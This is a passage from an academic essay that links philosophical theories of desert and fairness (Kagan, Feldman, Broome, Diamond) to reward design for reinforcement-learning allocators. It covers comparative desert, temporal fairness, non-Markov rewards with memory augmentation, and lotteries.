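where g(u, d) is highest when u = d. The simplest choice is g(u, d) = −|u − d|. Kagan finds it more plausible that each further unit away from the peak matters more than the last, as it does with −(u − d)². He also thinks the two sides of the peak should change with virtue. If either a saint or a sinner must get 10 units less than they deserve, it is better that the sinner does, and if one of them must get 10 units too much, it is better that the saint does. The formula allows for this because g can depend on d in any way.

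Feldman (1995), in *Adjusting utility for justice*, used the same idea to defend consequentialism against the charge that it ignores justice. On his view, the value of a pleasure or pain depends on both its size and how much the person deserves it. Given the numbers d_i, a designer can put this objective into a reward as easily as the utilitarian sum. The designer needs those numbers because the utilities alone don't determine how good an outcome is. Utilities of (10, 20) are ideal if the two people deserve 10 and 20, but not if they deserve 20 and 10.

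All peaked functions of this kind imply that moving someone closer to what they deserve is an improvement. A reviewer of Kagan's *The Geometry of Desert* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews doubts this. After the Second World War, West German courts gave some highly culpable people very lenient sentences. The reviewer suggests that such a sentence may be worse than none, even in terms of desert, because it treats the matter as settled and makes a mockery of what the person deserved. A designer could accommodate this by adding a dip to g near zero punishment, but g would then no longer rise steadily towards the peak.

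A different objection applies to every choice of g. *Ambiguities in Feldman's Desert-adjusted Values* (2009) distinguishes versions of Feldman's proposal that depend on how well people's outcomes fit their deserts, how great their deserts are, or both. It rejects them all, partly because justice involves comparisons between people, and each term in the sum depends on only one person.

### Comparing one person's shortfall with another's

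Comparative desert requires people's outcomes to stand in the right relation to one another, given what each deserves. Suppose A deserves 10 units of well-being and B deserves 20. According to the ratio view, which Kagan thinks is the most popular, B should always have twice as much as A. According to the equal-difference view, A and B should be the same number of units away from what they deserve, either both above or both below. If A's outcome is fixed and the allocator can choose B's, the views have the following implications.

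| A's outcome | B's outcome on the ratio view | B's outcome on the equal-difference view | B's outcome on noncomparative desert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 13 | 20 |
| 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
| 10 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 150 | 300 | 160 | 20 |

The last column never changes, because noncomparative desert ignores A when it assesses B. A sum of individual terms also ignores A when it assesses B, so it can't represent either comparative view. On the equal-difference view, if A has 10, it is better for B to have 20 than 15. A's term in the sum is the same either way, so g(20, 20) must be greater than g(15, 20). But if A has 5, it is better for B to have 15 than 20, so g(15, 20) must be greater than g(20, 20), which contradicts the first result. The same argument works for the ratio view with 10 in place of 15.

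A designer can still express comparative desert with a function that takes everyone's outcomes and deserts together, but not by scoring each person separately and adding up the scores. For two people, the function could be −|(d_1 − u_1) − (d_2 − u_2)|, where d_i is what person i deserves and u_i is their outcome. Its value is highest when both people fall short of what they deserve by the same amount, and it decreases as the gap between their shortfalls grows.

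The difference is easy to miss when the total is fixed. Suppose A and B must share 24 units, 6 fewer than they deserve between them. With g = −|u − d|, the splits (4, 20), (7, 17) and (8, 16) all score −6, so making A bear the whole loss scores the same as sharing it. With g = −(u − d)², the best split is (7, 17), as on the equal-difference view. If each squared gap is divided by d, the best split is (8, 16), as on the ratio view. A sum can therefore be highest at the split that a comparative view favours without ranking allocations as that view does. Hurka (2014), in his review *The Geometry of Desert, by Shelly Kagan*, considers this kind of agreement an attraction of views based on proportion. Their comparative and noncomparative parts always favour the same division of a fixed amount of happiness, and conflict only when the amount can change.

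When the amount can change, comparative desert may favour making someone worse off even when nobody benefits. If A is stuck at 5 and B has the 20 that she deserves, both comparative views favour reducing B's outcome. Comparative desert can also favour giving people more than they deserve. In Kagan's example, Bertha is far more virtuous than Alfred and has exactly what she deserves, but Alfred has more than either of them deserves. Raising Bertha above Alfred would be worse judged by what she herself deserves, but better judged by comparative desert. Kagan thinks both considerations have some force and that a complete theory would need a rate of exchange between them, which he doesn't offer.

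The two comparative views also require different measurements. Doubling all of A's numbers, for both outcome and desert, doubles the shortfall but leaves the fraction u_A/d_A unchanged, so only the equal-difference view needs A's units to be the same size as B's. Adding 100 to all of A's numbers changes the fraction but not the shortfall, so only the ratio view needs a meaningful zero. Robbins's doubts about comparing utilities between people therefore seem to be a problem only for the equal-difference view, but they also apply to the ratio view once someone claims that B deserves twice as much well-being as A.

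### Zero and negative desert

Kagan rejects the ratio view because of what it implies at and below zero. Suppose A deserves 0 and has 0, while B deserves 10. The ratio view requires u_A × 10 = u_B × 0, which is true whatever B has, even −50. Now suppose A deserves −10 but has −5, and B deserves 20. The ratio view then requires B to have 10, half of what she deserves, because a wicked person suffered too little. Hurka describes another case from the book, in which both people deserve to be happy, A is twice as virtuous as B, and B is unavoidably at −10. The ratio view seems to require that A suffer twice as much as B.

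In defence of ratios, the review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews compares the problem at zero to the impossibility of dividing by zero, which is no reason to give up long division. It adds that proportion is central to how people think about punishment, self-defence and taxation. Hurka suggests that a defender could call the division where A suffers twice as much as B the worst rather than the best. The defender could also decline to compare the virtuous with the vicious, since it isn't clear that anyone's happiness should be in proportion to someone else's deserved suffering. This removes the absurd recommendations, but the view would then give no guidance to an allocator whose cases include both kinds of people.

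Kagan himself proposes that comparative desert is satisfied when everyone's situation departs from noncomparative desert in the same direction and by the same loss of value, measured as the drop from each person's peak. If the peaks all have straight sides with the same slopes, this reduces to the equal-difference view. It gives sensible answers in the cases above: B should have 10 in the first and 25 in the second, and A should have 0 in the third.

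The equal-difference view also has difficulties. In Hurka's example, A has only half of what he deserves, and another person deserves five times as much as A. If A deserves 10 and has 5, the other person should have 45 of the 50 she deserves, which is nine times what A has. That will seem excessive to anyone who thinks she should have five times as much. Severe scarcity makes the problem worse. If A and B deserve 10 and 20 but there are only 6 units to share, equal shortfalls of 12 leave A at −2 and B at 8. Under the ratio view, they get 2 and 4.

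Kagan's objections therefore have little force against the ratio view when an allocator divides a fixed pot of benefits among people who all deserve something. The view still works if one person deserves nothing, because he gets nothing and the others share the pot. Kagan's cases arise when outcomes can be negative or when the allocator can change the total, as with penalties, layoffs and unpleasant shifts.

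### Claims in proportion to their strength

The philosopher John Broome applies proportion to claims of all kinds, including those that arise from need, rights or gratitude as well as desert. A person has a claim to a good if someone owes it to that person to provide it. Piller's *Treating Broome Fairly* explains that, for Broome, fairness requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength. If c_i is the strength of person i's claim and s_i is how far the allocator satisfies it, fairness is perfect when s_i/c_i is the same for everyone. Broome doesn't mean the proportion to be exact, but he does think that equal claims require equal satisfaction and that weaker claims require some satisfaction. If n people have equally strong claims to a divisible good and all of it is shared out, each should get 1/n of it.

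Fairness in this sense is relational, so one can't tell whether Mara was treated fairly just from what she got. An allocator can therefore be perfectly fair by giving nobody anything. If two people have equal claims to a good that only one can have, withholding it from both treats their claims equally, whereas giving it to either does not.

Broome's notion of fairness ranks withholding the good from both people above giving it to one of them, which conflicts with most welfarist rules. If each person has a utility of 1 without the good and 2 with it, giving it to one of them raises the sum of utilities from 2 to 3 and their product (Nash welfare) from 1 to 2, and leaves the minimum at 1. No function that rises with each person's utility can rank withholding higher.

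Broome thinks that claims should be satisfied, and that they should be satisfied in proportion to their strength. Only the second requirement belongs to fairness, so he doesn't conclude that allocators should waste goods to avoid unfairness. A doctor who can save either one patient or two others, all with equal claims, should save someone, because the benefit outweighs the unfairness. Broome also thinks a lottery can reduce the unfairness, since it gives people with equal claims equal chances. Piller thinks unfairness can outweigh the benefit in competitive settings. Two rival firms, for example, might each rather see a public resource go to neither of them than to the other.

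One could try to write the trade-off as total satisfaction minus λ times the unfairness. If two people have equal claims to one good, giving it to one of them scores 1 − λ and withholding it scores 0, so the agent withholds the good whenever λ is greater than 1. Broome offers no such formula. According to Piller, Broome thinks we have to judge each situation on its own merits, so he would presumably reject any fixed λ.

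The philosopher Brad Hooker objects that treating everyone equally badly can be unfair. If someone owes money to two people and burns it instead of paying them, it seems odd to call this fair. Piller similarly describes a lecturer who marks every essay by rolling dice. Piller replies to Hooker that the lecturer treats the students unjustly, but that we need a separate word for the comparative complaint. If the lecturer marked one essay properly and gave it a low mark, its author could object to having missed the chance of a lucky roll. This seems right, and it makes the dispute partly about words. But it also means that a designer who rewarded an agent only for Broome's kind of fairness would have no objection to marking every essay by dice.

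Hooker also objects to giving weak claims any chance against much stronger ones. If one person needs a medicine to save her life and another needs it to save his little finger, Hooker sees nothing unfair in giving it to her. Piller prefers an example in which the benefit is the same for both. Two people finish a task early and one can go home. If one did 51% of the work, a draw weighted 51 to 49 seems fair to him. If one did 90%, he thinks sending the other home would be seriously unfair, and it is better to let the harder worker go than to risk that in a draw. Piller argues that Broome can agree, because a weighted draw is a fair procedure but may produce an unfair result, and that unfairness grows as the claims diverge. This defence relies on a further judgement about which unfairness is worse, which Broome's theory doesn't supply.

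Kirkpatrick and Eastwood raise a more practical worry, that it is almost impossible to calculate how strong claims are. Piller answers that it is sometimes easy, as when one person has worked nine hours on a shared task and another has worked one. Comparing the loss of an arm with the loss of a finger is harder. When he tries, he puts the stronger claim's share anywhere from about 75% to 98%. If 100 units of a divisible good were split this way, the weaker claimant would get between 2 and 25 units.

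### Performance, luck and natural talent

Most people care how a distribution came about. Miller's *In Defence of Desert* reports that in many experiments, people asked to divide money among others who had completed tasks strongly tended to give more to those who performed better. An even split that seems fair between equal performers therefore seems less fair when one did better, although the sums are the same. Miller notes an exception when the person dividing the money is also the better performer, since politeness may then keep them from taking the larger share.

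These experiments show that performance matters to people, but performance combines effort, ability and luck, and people who give more to the better performer could be rewarding any of the three. The experiments also don't establish that the better performer deserves more, since people could be wrong about who deserves what.

According to Wu, the dominant view among philosophers is now scepticism about desert, by which he means the view that ethical and political theory should avoid the concept. The best-known source of such doubts is John Rawls, who wrote in 1971 that "no one deserves his place in the distribution of native endowments" (quoted in Skow's *A Solution to the Problem of Indeterminate Desert*). Suppose a gifted carpenter makes twice as many chairs as a less gifted one in the same time. The extra chairs come from a talent she did nothing to earn, so paying her double would reward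 her for being lucky at birth.

A defender of desert can reply that the maker of the chairs deserves pay for them and doesn't have to deserve her talent. Whether this works depends on whether a person must deserve, or at least be responsible for, everything that contributes to a desert base. The case of the poisoned diners suggests that responsibility isn't always necessary, but it concerns compensation for a harm, and someone could accept it and still require responsibility for rewards. Another reply is to reward effort instead of output. A sceptic can then point out that the ability to work hard also depends on temperament and upbringing. Taken to its end, this reasoning leaves nothing to serve as a desert base. Some readers have found arguments in Rawls that nobody deserves anything, though Skow assumes that this conclusion is false.

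### What an allocator has to know

Because desert depends on past conduct, two workers with the same job, savings and needs today may deserve different amounts, for instance if one has covered the other's shifts for a year. A description of their present circumstances is therefore not enough unless it includes that history. The designer must decide how far back the record goes and how to combine its entries. Kagan adds a person's virtues and vices together, but a reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that this gives someone who has been both very cruel and very generous the same desert as someone who has been neither. The reviewer also doubts that people deserve an exact amount rather than something within a range.

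The record can create a puzzle if it includes how people have treated others. Suppose a manager deserves a bonus only if she gave her staff what they deserved, and what they deserved depends on how they treated her. Skow discusses a simple theory of this kind, due to Kagan, in which people deserve either love or hate, and deserve love only if they give others what they deserve. If Frank and Stella love each other, we can consistently suppose either that both deserve love or that both deserve hate. If Frank loves Stella and she hates him, no supposition about what they deserve is consistent.

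Skow's solution is to let desert vary continuously and depend partly on other conduct. For example, love and desert could each be measured from 0 to 1, with each person's desert the average of two scores. The first score is for other conduct and is 1 for both Frank and Stella. The second is 1 minus the gap between the love they give and the love the other person deserves. If Frank gives 1 and Stella gives 0, Frank's desert is f = (1 + s)/2 and Stella's is s = 1 − f/2. The only solution is f = 0.8 and s = 0.6.

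Even a complete record does not determine what should count as the base. Suppose Dana works 6 hours and makes 12 chairs, Eli works 10 hours and makes 8, and an agent applies the ratio view to a bonus of £320. If output is the base, Dana gets £192 and Eli £128. If hours are the base, Dana gets £120 and Eli £200. The record and formula are the same in both cases, but the choice of base reverses who gets more. On Rendall's view, being worse off itself gives people a stronger claim to welfare, which could change the answer again.

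Broome's theory leaves a similar gap. Piller points out that if people have a claim to a reasonably long life, a young patient has a stronger claim to scarce treatment than an old one, but if the claim is to medical care, their ages make no difference. An agent that learned how strong claims are from how people divide things would adopt popular beliefs about desert that many philosophers reject. It might also learn something different from people dividing money between strangers than from people dividing their own.

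## Fairness over time, Markov rewards and memory

An allocator may need a record of its own past decisions as well as of other people's conduct. Alamdari and colleagues consider sending 80,000 vaccine doses to two countries, A and B. Under a staggered plan, A gets 20,000 doses a month for the first two months and B gets 20,000 a month for the next two. Under an even plan, both countries get 10,000 doses a month for four months. Either way, each country gets 40,000 doses, but B could reasonably object to the staggered plan. COVAX, the international programme for sharing COVID vaccines, aimed for participating countries to progress at the same rate, and its allocation algorithm accounted for past deliveries.

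A welfarist could explain B's objection without treating the order of doses as important in itself. Early doses may prevent infections that late ones can't, so A may be healthier under the staggered plan, and the utility vectors would then differ. Alamdari and colleagues say that the even plan seems fairer particularly if early access is a proxy for better health. But whatever explains the difference between the plans, the final dose count doesn't capture it.

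### When to assess fairness

In this example, the status function U(ξ_t) counts the doses each country has received by step t, where ξ_t is the history up to that step. A function W combines the counts into one score, and an extended function W_ex does the same for several assessments at once.

Suppose W is the negative of the gap between the countries, in thousands of doses, and W_ex is the sum of these scores. Under the staggered plan, the gap is 20 after one month, 40 after two, 20 after three and 0 after four. The plan's fairness score depends on when the assessments take place.

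| Notion | Formula | Assessments | Staggered plan | Even plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term fairness | W(U(ξ_T)), where T is the last step | End of month 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Periodic fairness, with period p | W_ex(U(ξ_p), U(ξ_2p), ...) | Every two months | −40 | 0 |
| Anytime fairness | Periodic fairness with p = 1 | Every month | −80 | 0 |
| Bounded fairness | W_ex(U(ξ_t1), ..., U(ξ_tk)), at the times when a filter B(ξ_t) equals 1 | Once 60,000 doses have arrived | −20 | 0 |

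*Temporal Fairness in Multiwinner Voting* (2023) draws a similar distinction for repeated elections, between global standards, which assess people's welfare over the whole period, and local ones, which assess it at set intervals. *Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning (FAReL)* (2025) defines fairness over any stretch of a recorded history, such as the applicants an employer has seen and its decisions about them.

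The way scores combine over time also matters. Suppose the countries need another 80,000 doses and B goes first this time. Adding up the monthly gaps gives −160 for the eight months, so the second round appears to double the unfairness. One could instead track how far each country is above or below the average. A is above it by 10, 20, 10 and 0 in the first four months and below it by the same amounts in the next four, so its overall advantage is zero. This requires knowing which country was ahead each month, which a single monthly score leaves out.

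### Tasks that no Markov reward can express

These scores depend on the history, so a Markov reward may be unable to express them. Abel and colleagues studied three ways in which a designer might specify a task:

- a set of acceptable policies, each of which must have a higher expected return than every policy outside the set;
- a partial ordering of policies, which says that some are better than others and may leave some pairs unranked;
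- a partial ordering of trajectories of a fixed length.

For each type, they proved that some tasks have no Markov reward, and one small example is enough for all three. An agent visits a left state and then a right state, and takes action 1 or action 2 in each. The designer wants it to take each action exactly once. The good runs are therefore (1, 2) and (2, 1), and the bad ones are (1, 1) and (2, 2). Let x_1 and x_2 be the rewards for the two actions on the left, and y_1 and y_2 the discounted rewards for them on the right. The returns of the good runs add up to

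(x_1 + y_2) + (x_2 + y_1),

and those of the bad runs add up to

(x_1 + y_1) + (x_2 + y_2).

These sums are equal, so the good runs can't both score higher than both bad ones. In this example, a deterministic policy fixes one action for each state, so the same argument applies to policies.

The theorem shows only that some environments have such tasks. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, informally restate it as a claim about every finite environment, which is too strong. An environment with one state and one action has only one policy, and any reward expresses the task of following it.

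Abel and colleagues also measured how common the problem is in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. For each setting, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies and used a linear program to find a suitable reward or establish that none existed. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward, and the share with one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Real tasks aren't random sets of policies, so these figures don't measure how often designers would run into the problem. But fairness tasks may be especially prone to it, because quite different courses of action can be equally fair.

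### Taking turns

Turn-taking is a case of this kind. Suppose Noor and Piet both want a physiotherapist's one free appointment each week, and whoever missed out last week should get it this week. Over two weeks, it is fair to treat each of them once, in either order, and unfair to treat either of them twice. If the state records only the week and that both are waiting, this is the example above, with treating Noor as action 1 and treating Piet as action 2. With that state, no Markov reward ranks both fair runs above both unfair ones.

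A designer could still get a fair result by fixing a schedule. Suppose the reward is 1 for treating Noor in the first week, 1 for treating Piet in the second, and 0 otherwise. The undiscounted returns are as follows.

| First week | Second week | Fair? | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noor | Piet | Yes | 2 |
| Piet | Noor | Yes | 0 |
| Noor | Noor | No | 1 |
| Piet | Piet | No | 1 |

The best run is fair, but the other fair run scores lower than both unfair ones. If Noor is ill in the first week and Piet takes her place, treating Piet again in the second week gets a higher reward than treating Noor, although it is Noor's turn.

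A later theorem by Bowling and colleagues helps explain the difficulty. According to Abel and Ho, it shows that a Markov reward can represent a preference over policies if and only if the preference satisfies the four standard axioms of expected utility and a fifth, called temporal γ-indifference. Roughly, under the fifth axiom, adding the same step to the start of two histories multiplies the difference in their value by a factor that can't be negative. An earlier step can therefore shrink a preference but never reverse it. Turn-taking requires a reversal, because whichever of Noor and Piet was treated last week, it is better to treat the other now.

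### Adding a memory to the state

A Markov reward can distinguish the physiotherapist's fair runs from the unfair ones if the state records who had the last appointment. The memory m starts as "nobody" and changes each week to the name of the patient treated. The reward is 1 if m is one patient's name and the physiotherapist treats the other, and 0 otherwise. Both fair runs then earn a reward in the second week, and neither unfair run does. The reward depends only on m and the latest action, so it is Markov on the enlarged state (s, m), although it isn't Markov on s alone.

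In general, a memory augmentation has a finite set M of memory states, a starting memory and an update rule μ, so that

m_{t+1} = μ(m_t, a_t, s_{t+1}).

The agent has to see this memory too. If a designer calculated the reward from a hidden log, an agent that saw only the original state couldn't tell whose turn it was. An agent that sees the memory can follow a policy that is Markov on the enlarged state, and *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (2025) proves that some such policy is optimal for one family of history-based objectives.

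Designers often build such memories as reward machines. A reward machine is a finite-state automaton that outputs a reward at each step. It has a fixed number of internal states, reads events one at a time, and moves between states by fixed rules. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025), a mining agent later receives a reward of 1 if it has collected gold and 1.1 if it has collected platinum, so the machine has to record which metal the agent collected.

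### How much memory is enough

Alamdari and colleagues proved that a finite memory can make the status function U Markov exactly when U is "value-regular". This means that U takes finitely many values and that, for each value, some finite-state automaton recognises the histories that produce it. Their running example of sharing doughnuts among children shows how each requirement can fail.

| What U reports | Possible values | Value-regular? |
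|---|---|---|
| Which of three children got the last doughnut | 4, including nobody | Yes |
| Each of three children's counts, but never above 8 | 9³ = 729 | Yes |
| Each child's exact count, however high | Unlimited | No |
| Whether A or B has had more, or they are level | 3 | No |

The last case fails, even though U has only three values, because the memory has to store the size of the lead, which can grow without limit. If A is ahead by 50 doughnuts, B needs 50 more to draw level. An automaton with 50 internal states, for example, can't distinguish 51 different leads.

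If U is value-regular, a finite memory is enough, because it can run one automaton for each value in parallel, and exactly one of them accepts the history so far. Conversely, if a finite memory is enough, the original state and the memory together form a finite-state automaton that recognises the histories for each value, so U is value-regular.

Exact counts therefore need unlimited memory in theory, but real runs usually end. If three children share 24 doughnuts, only 2,925 combinations of counts can occur during the run. But the number grows quickly. With five people and 100 doughnuts, there are about 97 million combinations, far more than an agent could try one by one.

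Other researchers have added more powerful memory to reward machines. *Reward Machines* (2020) notes that the basic version can't count how many times an agent has reached a state. *Counting Reward Automata* (2023) adds counters with no upper limit, and *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds a stack, which stores symbols and returns the most recent first. These extensions don't contradict the theorem, because their memory isn't finite.

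### When a fairness score works as a reward

Making U Markov does not by itself turn a fairness score into a reward. Alamdari and colleagues give three further conditions under which standard learning algorithms apply:

1. The score first combines everyone's standing at each step into a single number, w_t = W(U(ξ_t)), and only then combines these numbers over time.
2. It combines them as a discounted sum, w_1 + γw_2 + γ²w_3 + ...
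3. Each w_t depends only on the current state, including the memory.

The reward for reaching a state is then W(U) in that state. For periodic or bounded fairness, the state must also include whether a check is due. For example, checking every p steps requires a counter that runs from 0 to p − 1. If the run has a fixed length and there is no discounting, the reward is W(U) when a check is due and 0 otherwise.

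The second condition excludes a score that depends only on the worst moment, min(w_1, ..., w_T). But a designer can often still encode such a score by adding memory to the state. If the state also stores the lowest w so far, the reward can be w_1 at the first step and the change in that lowest value at each later step. Without discounting, these rewards add up to the minimum.

Welfare functions of people's total returns need a similar fix, because the best action can depend on the totals so far even when the rest of the state is the same. Suppose welfare is the lower of two people's totals plus half the higher one. On the last step, an agent can give the first person 3 units or the second person 2. If their totals so far are (0, 5), helping the first person is better, by 5.5 to 3.5. If the totals are (5, 0), helping the second is better, by 4.5 to 4. Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026), in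 *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*, therefore add the running totals to the state. They train a small network on this larger state and use it to adjust the action probabilities of an existing agent trained without regard to fairness. They report large gains in welfare with little loss of ordinary performance.

Time preferences create another need for memory. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) showed that an agent can't generally combine the Markov rewards of people who discount the future at different rates into one Markov reward. If Ann's discount factor is 0.5 and Ben's is 0.9, then after five steps a unit of reward counts for 0.03 in Ann's total and 0.59 in Ben's. An agent that adds the two totals has to know how much time has passed. Pitis's scheme for combining these rewards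 needs only one extra parameter for each person.

### Doughnuts and loans

Alamdari and colleagues tested several kinds of memory in two simulations. In the first, a shop bakes one doughnut at each of 100 steps and has five customers, each present with probability 0.8. The server picks a customer, and the doughnut goes to waste if that customer is absent. The reward at each step is 0 if the doughnut went to waste. Otherwise it is the sum of log(count + 1) over the customers, a version of Nash welfare, where count is the number of doughnuts a customer has received so far. Because the server is rewarded at every step, it gains by keeping the counts even throughout the run, not just at the end.

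All the learners used deep Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates the long-run reward of each action. One stored every customer's exact count. Another stored only how far each count exceeded the lowest, and a third reset the counts to zero whenever they were all equal. A fourth had no separate memory but used a recurrent network, which can learn to carry information forward from earlier steps.

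The paper's own method, FairQCM, stored the exact counts and generated extra training data. Because the designer wrote the memory's update rule, the learner can compute the reward that the same step would have earned with different counts. After each real step, FairQCM added up to 32 of these imagined experiences, with each customer's count one or two higher than the real one. FairQCM achieved higher Nash welfare than the other learners, though the recurrent network stopped wasting doughnuts sooner.

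In the second simulation, a bank could make one loan at each of 40 steps. Two applicants in group A initially had a 50% chance of repaying, and two in group B had a 90% chance. Repaying a loan raised a person's chance of repaying the next one by ten percentage points, and defaulting lowered it by the same amount. The fairness score was the negative of the difference between the two groups' loan counts, and the bank faced a large penalty if its profit margin was below 10%. All the methods met the profit target, and FairQCM again had the best fairness score.

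These results show that an agent can have an adequate record and still not learn to use it well. In the doughnut shop, the learner with exact counts had the same information as FairQCM but did worse. Some of FairQCM's advantage may have come from heavier training, since it used 2,048 experiences in each update and the other learner used 64. The lending score is also a narrow measure of fairness. It counts a loan that ends in default as a benefit, and it would be perfect if one member of each group got all of that group's loans.

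### Discounting past allocations

Exact records grow with the length of the run. Kumar and Yeoh (2025), in *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons*, propose letting old allocations fade. If u_i^t is what person i gets at step t, the memory is

Z_i^t = γ_p Z_i^{t−1} + u_i^t,

where γ_p is between 0 and 1. A value of 1 gives exact totals and a value of 0 ignores the past. With γ_p = 0.9, an allocation loses half its weight in about 6.6 steps, and with 0.99 it takes 69.

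The argument for discounting is that it reduces the number of possible states. If nobody can get more than u_max in one step, exact totals can reach (t + 1)u_max by step t, but discounted totals never exceed u_max/(1 − γ_p). If u_max is 1 and we round totals to the nearest unit, exact totals require about 10,000 levels per person after 10,000 steps, while discounted totals with γ_p = 0.99 require about 100 however long the run lasts. The number of states still grows exponentially with the number of people, but for ten people, discounting reduces it from about 10⁴⁰ to 10²⁰.

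Kumar and Yeoh tested this with ten people who competed for two items at each step. Two of the ten consistently valued the items highly, so an agent that maximised total utility would keep serving them. Kumar and Yeoh trained agents for a million steps on runs of 100 to 10,000 steps, using either the lowest total or Nash welfare as the fairness objective. They measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same. Agents with exact totals did well on runs of up to 500 steps, but at 10,000 they were no fairer than agents with no memory. Discounting kept inequality low at every length, provided γ_p suited the objective. A value of 0.9 was enough for Nash welfare, but the lowest total required 0.99.

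The experiment shows only that exact totals made learning slow. A million steps is just 100 runs of 10,000 steps, and Kumar and Yeoh accept that an agent with exact totals might eventually learn, given far more training. The number of states may not fully explain the slowness, since the neural network received ten memory values in every version that had a memory. With Nash welfare, each further item also adds less to the logarithm of an exact total as that total grows, so the training signal weakens over a long run.

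Discounting also changes what counts as fair. Suppose Alice is alone for ten rounds and gets 1 unit in each, and then Bob joins. An allocator that uses exact totals and favours the worse-off person gives Bob the next ten rounds. If it discounts past units by γ_p = 0.9 per round, Bob catches up after five, which seems kinder to Alice, who took nothing from him. But the same discounting gives someone who received 2 units seven rounds ago priority over someone who has just received 1, because the 2 older units count as only 0.96. That priority would be hard to defend for housing or medical care.

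Kumar and Yeoh cite psychological evidence that people give less weight to distant events and forgive more as time passes, but that evidence doesn't establish that an allocator should do the same. They calculate the Gini coefficient from exact, undiscounted totals, so their results support discounting as a way to train an agent towards long-run equality, not as a definition of equality.

They also claim that any long-term fairness memory must fade in a similar way, but their proof covers only memories that update by a linear formula. A memory that stores how far each person's count is above the lowest doesn't update linearly, and its entries stay small as long as the agent keeps the counts close together. If five people take strict turns, every entry is 0 or 1.

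### What one run can show

With enough memory, a designer could store the entire run ξ in the state and pay the agent f(ξ) on the last step, for any function f of the history. If runs have a fixed length and there is no discounting, the expected return is exactly E[f(ξ)]. Whether a fairness score is Markov therefore depends largely on what the state records. The Markov restriction still matters in practice, because a state that contains the whole history almost never recurs, and an agent learns little from a state it visits only once.

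Even a complete record describes only one run. Abel and colleagues give a second counterexample in which an acceptable policy differs from an unacceptable one only in a state that the agent never reaches. No reward can separate the two policies, and adding memory would not help, because their histories are identical. The same problem arises with the corrupt housing official who would have ignored the waiting list but never had occasion to.

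People's responses to a policy can be another obstacle. *Simulating Eutopia* (2026) describes a lending simulator in which the population changes in response to the lender's decisions. Making that process Markov would require including the policy itself in the state, and the paper concludes that the learning problem would then no longer be well-posed.

Designers can sometimes include more in the record by treating many decisions as one run. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) considers an AI system that recommends universities and repeatedly leaves out one that offers suitable programmes. A memory that lasts from one answer to the next would reveal this pattern, which no single answer shows. But it can't show each university's chance of appearing in an answer, or how the system would have treated that university in a separate run.

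## Fair chances and lotteries

Suppose a hospital has one kidney and two patients, Ann and Ben, who need it equally, would benefit equally and have waited equally long. Many people think the hospital should toss a coin rather than just give the kidney to one of them. One patient still goes without, but the toss gives that patient a chance they would not otherwise have had. A record of who received the kidney doesn't show whether the other patient had that chance.

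Ex ante fairness concerns the chances people had, and ex post fairness concerns what they ended up with. A coin toss for a single kidney gives the patients equal chances ex ante, although no allocation can make their outcomes equal ex post. Lotteries are common in practice. Borah (2019), in *Individual Sense of Justice and Harsanyi's Impartial Observer*, gives examples from public housing, school and college admissions, US green cards and military drafts.

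### Diamond's objection to Harsanyi

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond used a choice of this kind to criticise John Harsanyi's argument for utilitarianism. Harsanyi had imagined an impartial observer who compares social arrangements without knowing which member of society he will be. Harsanyi assumed that the observer and the members all rank risky prospects by expected utility, and that the observer adopts each person's preferences when he imagines being that person. As Borah explains, the observer must then rank arrangements by a weighted average of everyone's expected utilities. If he is equally likely to be anyone, he ranks them by the sum of expected utilities, as a utilitarian would.

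Let a patient's utility be 1 with the kidney and 0 without it. If the hospital gives the kidney to Ann, the expected utilities are (1, 0), and if it tosses a coin, they are (0.5, 0.5). Both pairs add up to 1, so Harsanyi's observer is indifferent. Diamond thought the toss was better because it gives both people a "fair shake".

A utilitarian could answer that lotteries have useful side effects, such as making favouritism harder. But those effects would change people's utilities, and the toss can still seem better even if we assume it has no such effects.

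### Why no expected return favours the toss

An agent that maximises expected return has the same difficulty, whatever its reward function. Suppose the agent makes its random choice internally, so that the run records only who received the kidney. Let ξ_A be the run in which Ann gets it and ξ_B the run in which Ben does. For any function f of the history, the expected return of tossing is

J(toss) = ½f(ξ_A) + ½f(ξ_B).

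An average of two numbers can't exceed the larger one, so giving the kidney outright to the patient whose run scores higher has at least as high an expected return as tossing a coin. If the two runs score the same, all three policies tie. The same holds for any mixture of policies. If an agent follows π_1 with probability p and π_2 otherwise, its expected return is pJ(π_1) + (1 − p)J(π_2), which can't exceed the larger of J(π_1) and J(π_2).

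The proof lets f depend on the whole history, so it also covers rewards that aren't Markov. Adding memory, which made turn-taking expressible, therefore doesn't help here, and neither does learning f from more data. The proof does assume that the run leaves out the toss, so a designer could avoid the result by describing the prize as "a kidney won by a fair lottery".

The toss can still be one of several optimal policies, but the objective gives the agent no reason to prefer it. Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014), in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, restate a standard theorem that when an agent maximises a single sum of discounted rewards over an unlimited horizon, some optimal policy is deterministic and depends only on the current state. So an agent that always picks Ann can do as well as one that tosses. Even a small difference in expected reward also breaks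 the tie. If the reward counts years of life and the agent predicts 10.01 more years for Ann and 10 for Ben, tossing is worse than giving Ann the kidney.

### The independence axiom

A preference for the toss violates the independence axiom of expected utility theory. Under this axiom, if you prefer L to M, you should also prefer "L with probability p, otherwise N" to "M with probability p, otherwise N", for any N and any p above 0. Likewise, if you are indifferent between L and M, you should be indifferent between the two mixtures. Suppose the hospital is indifferent between giving the kidney to Ann and giving it to Ben. Let L be giving it to Ann, let M and N both be giving it to Ben, and let p be one half. The first mixture is a coin toss and the second is simply giving Ben the kidney, so the hospital should be indifferent between them.

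The usual defence of independence is that only one side of the coin will come up, so if tails leads to N either way, N seems irrelevant to what should happen on heads. Someone who agrees with Diamond can reply that the tails outcome gave Ben his chance, and that this chance matters to fairness even if the coin lands on heads.

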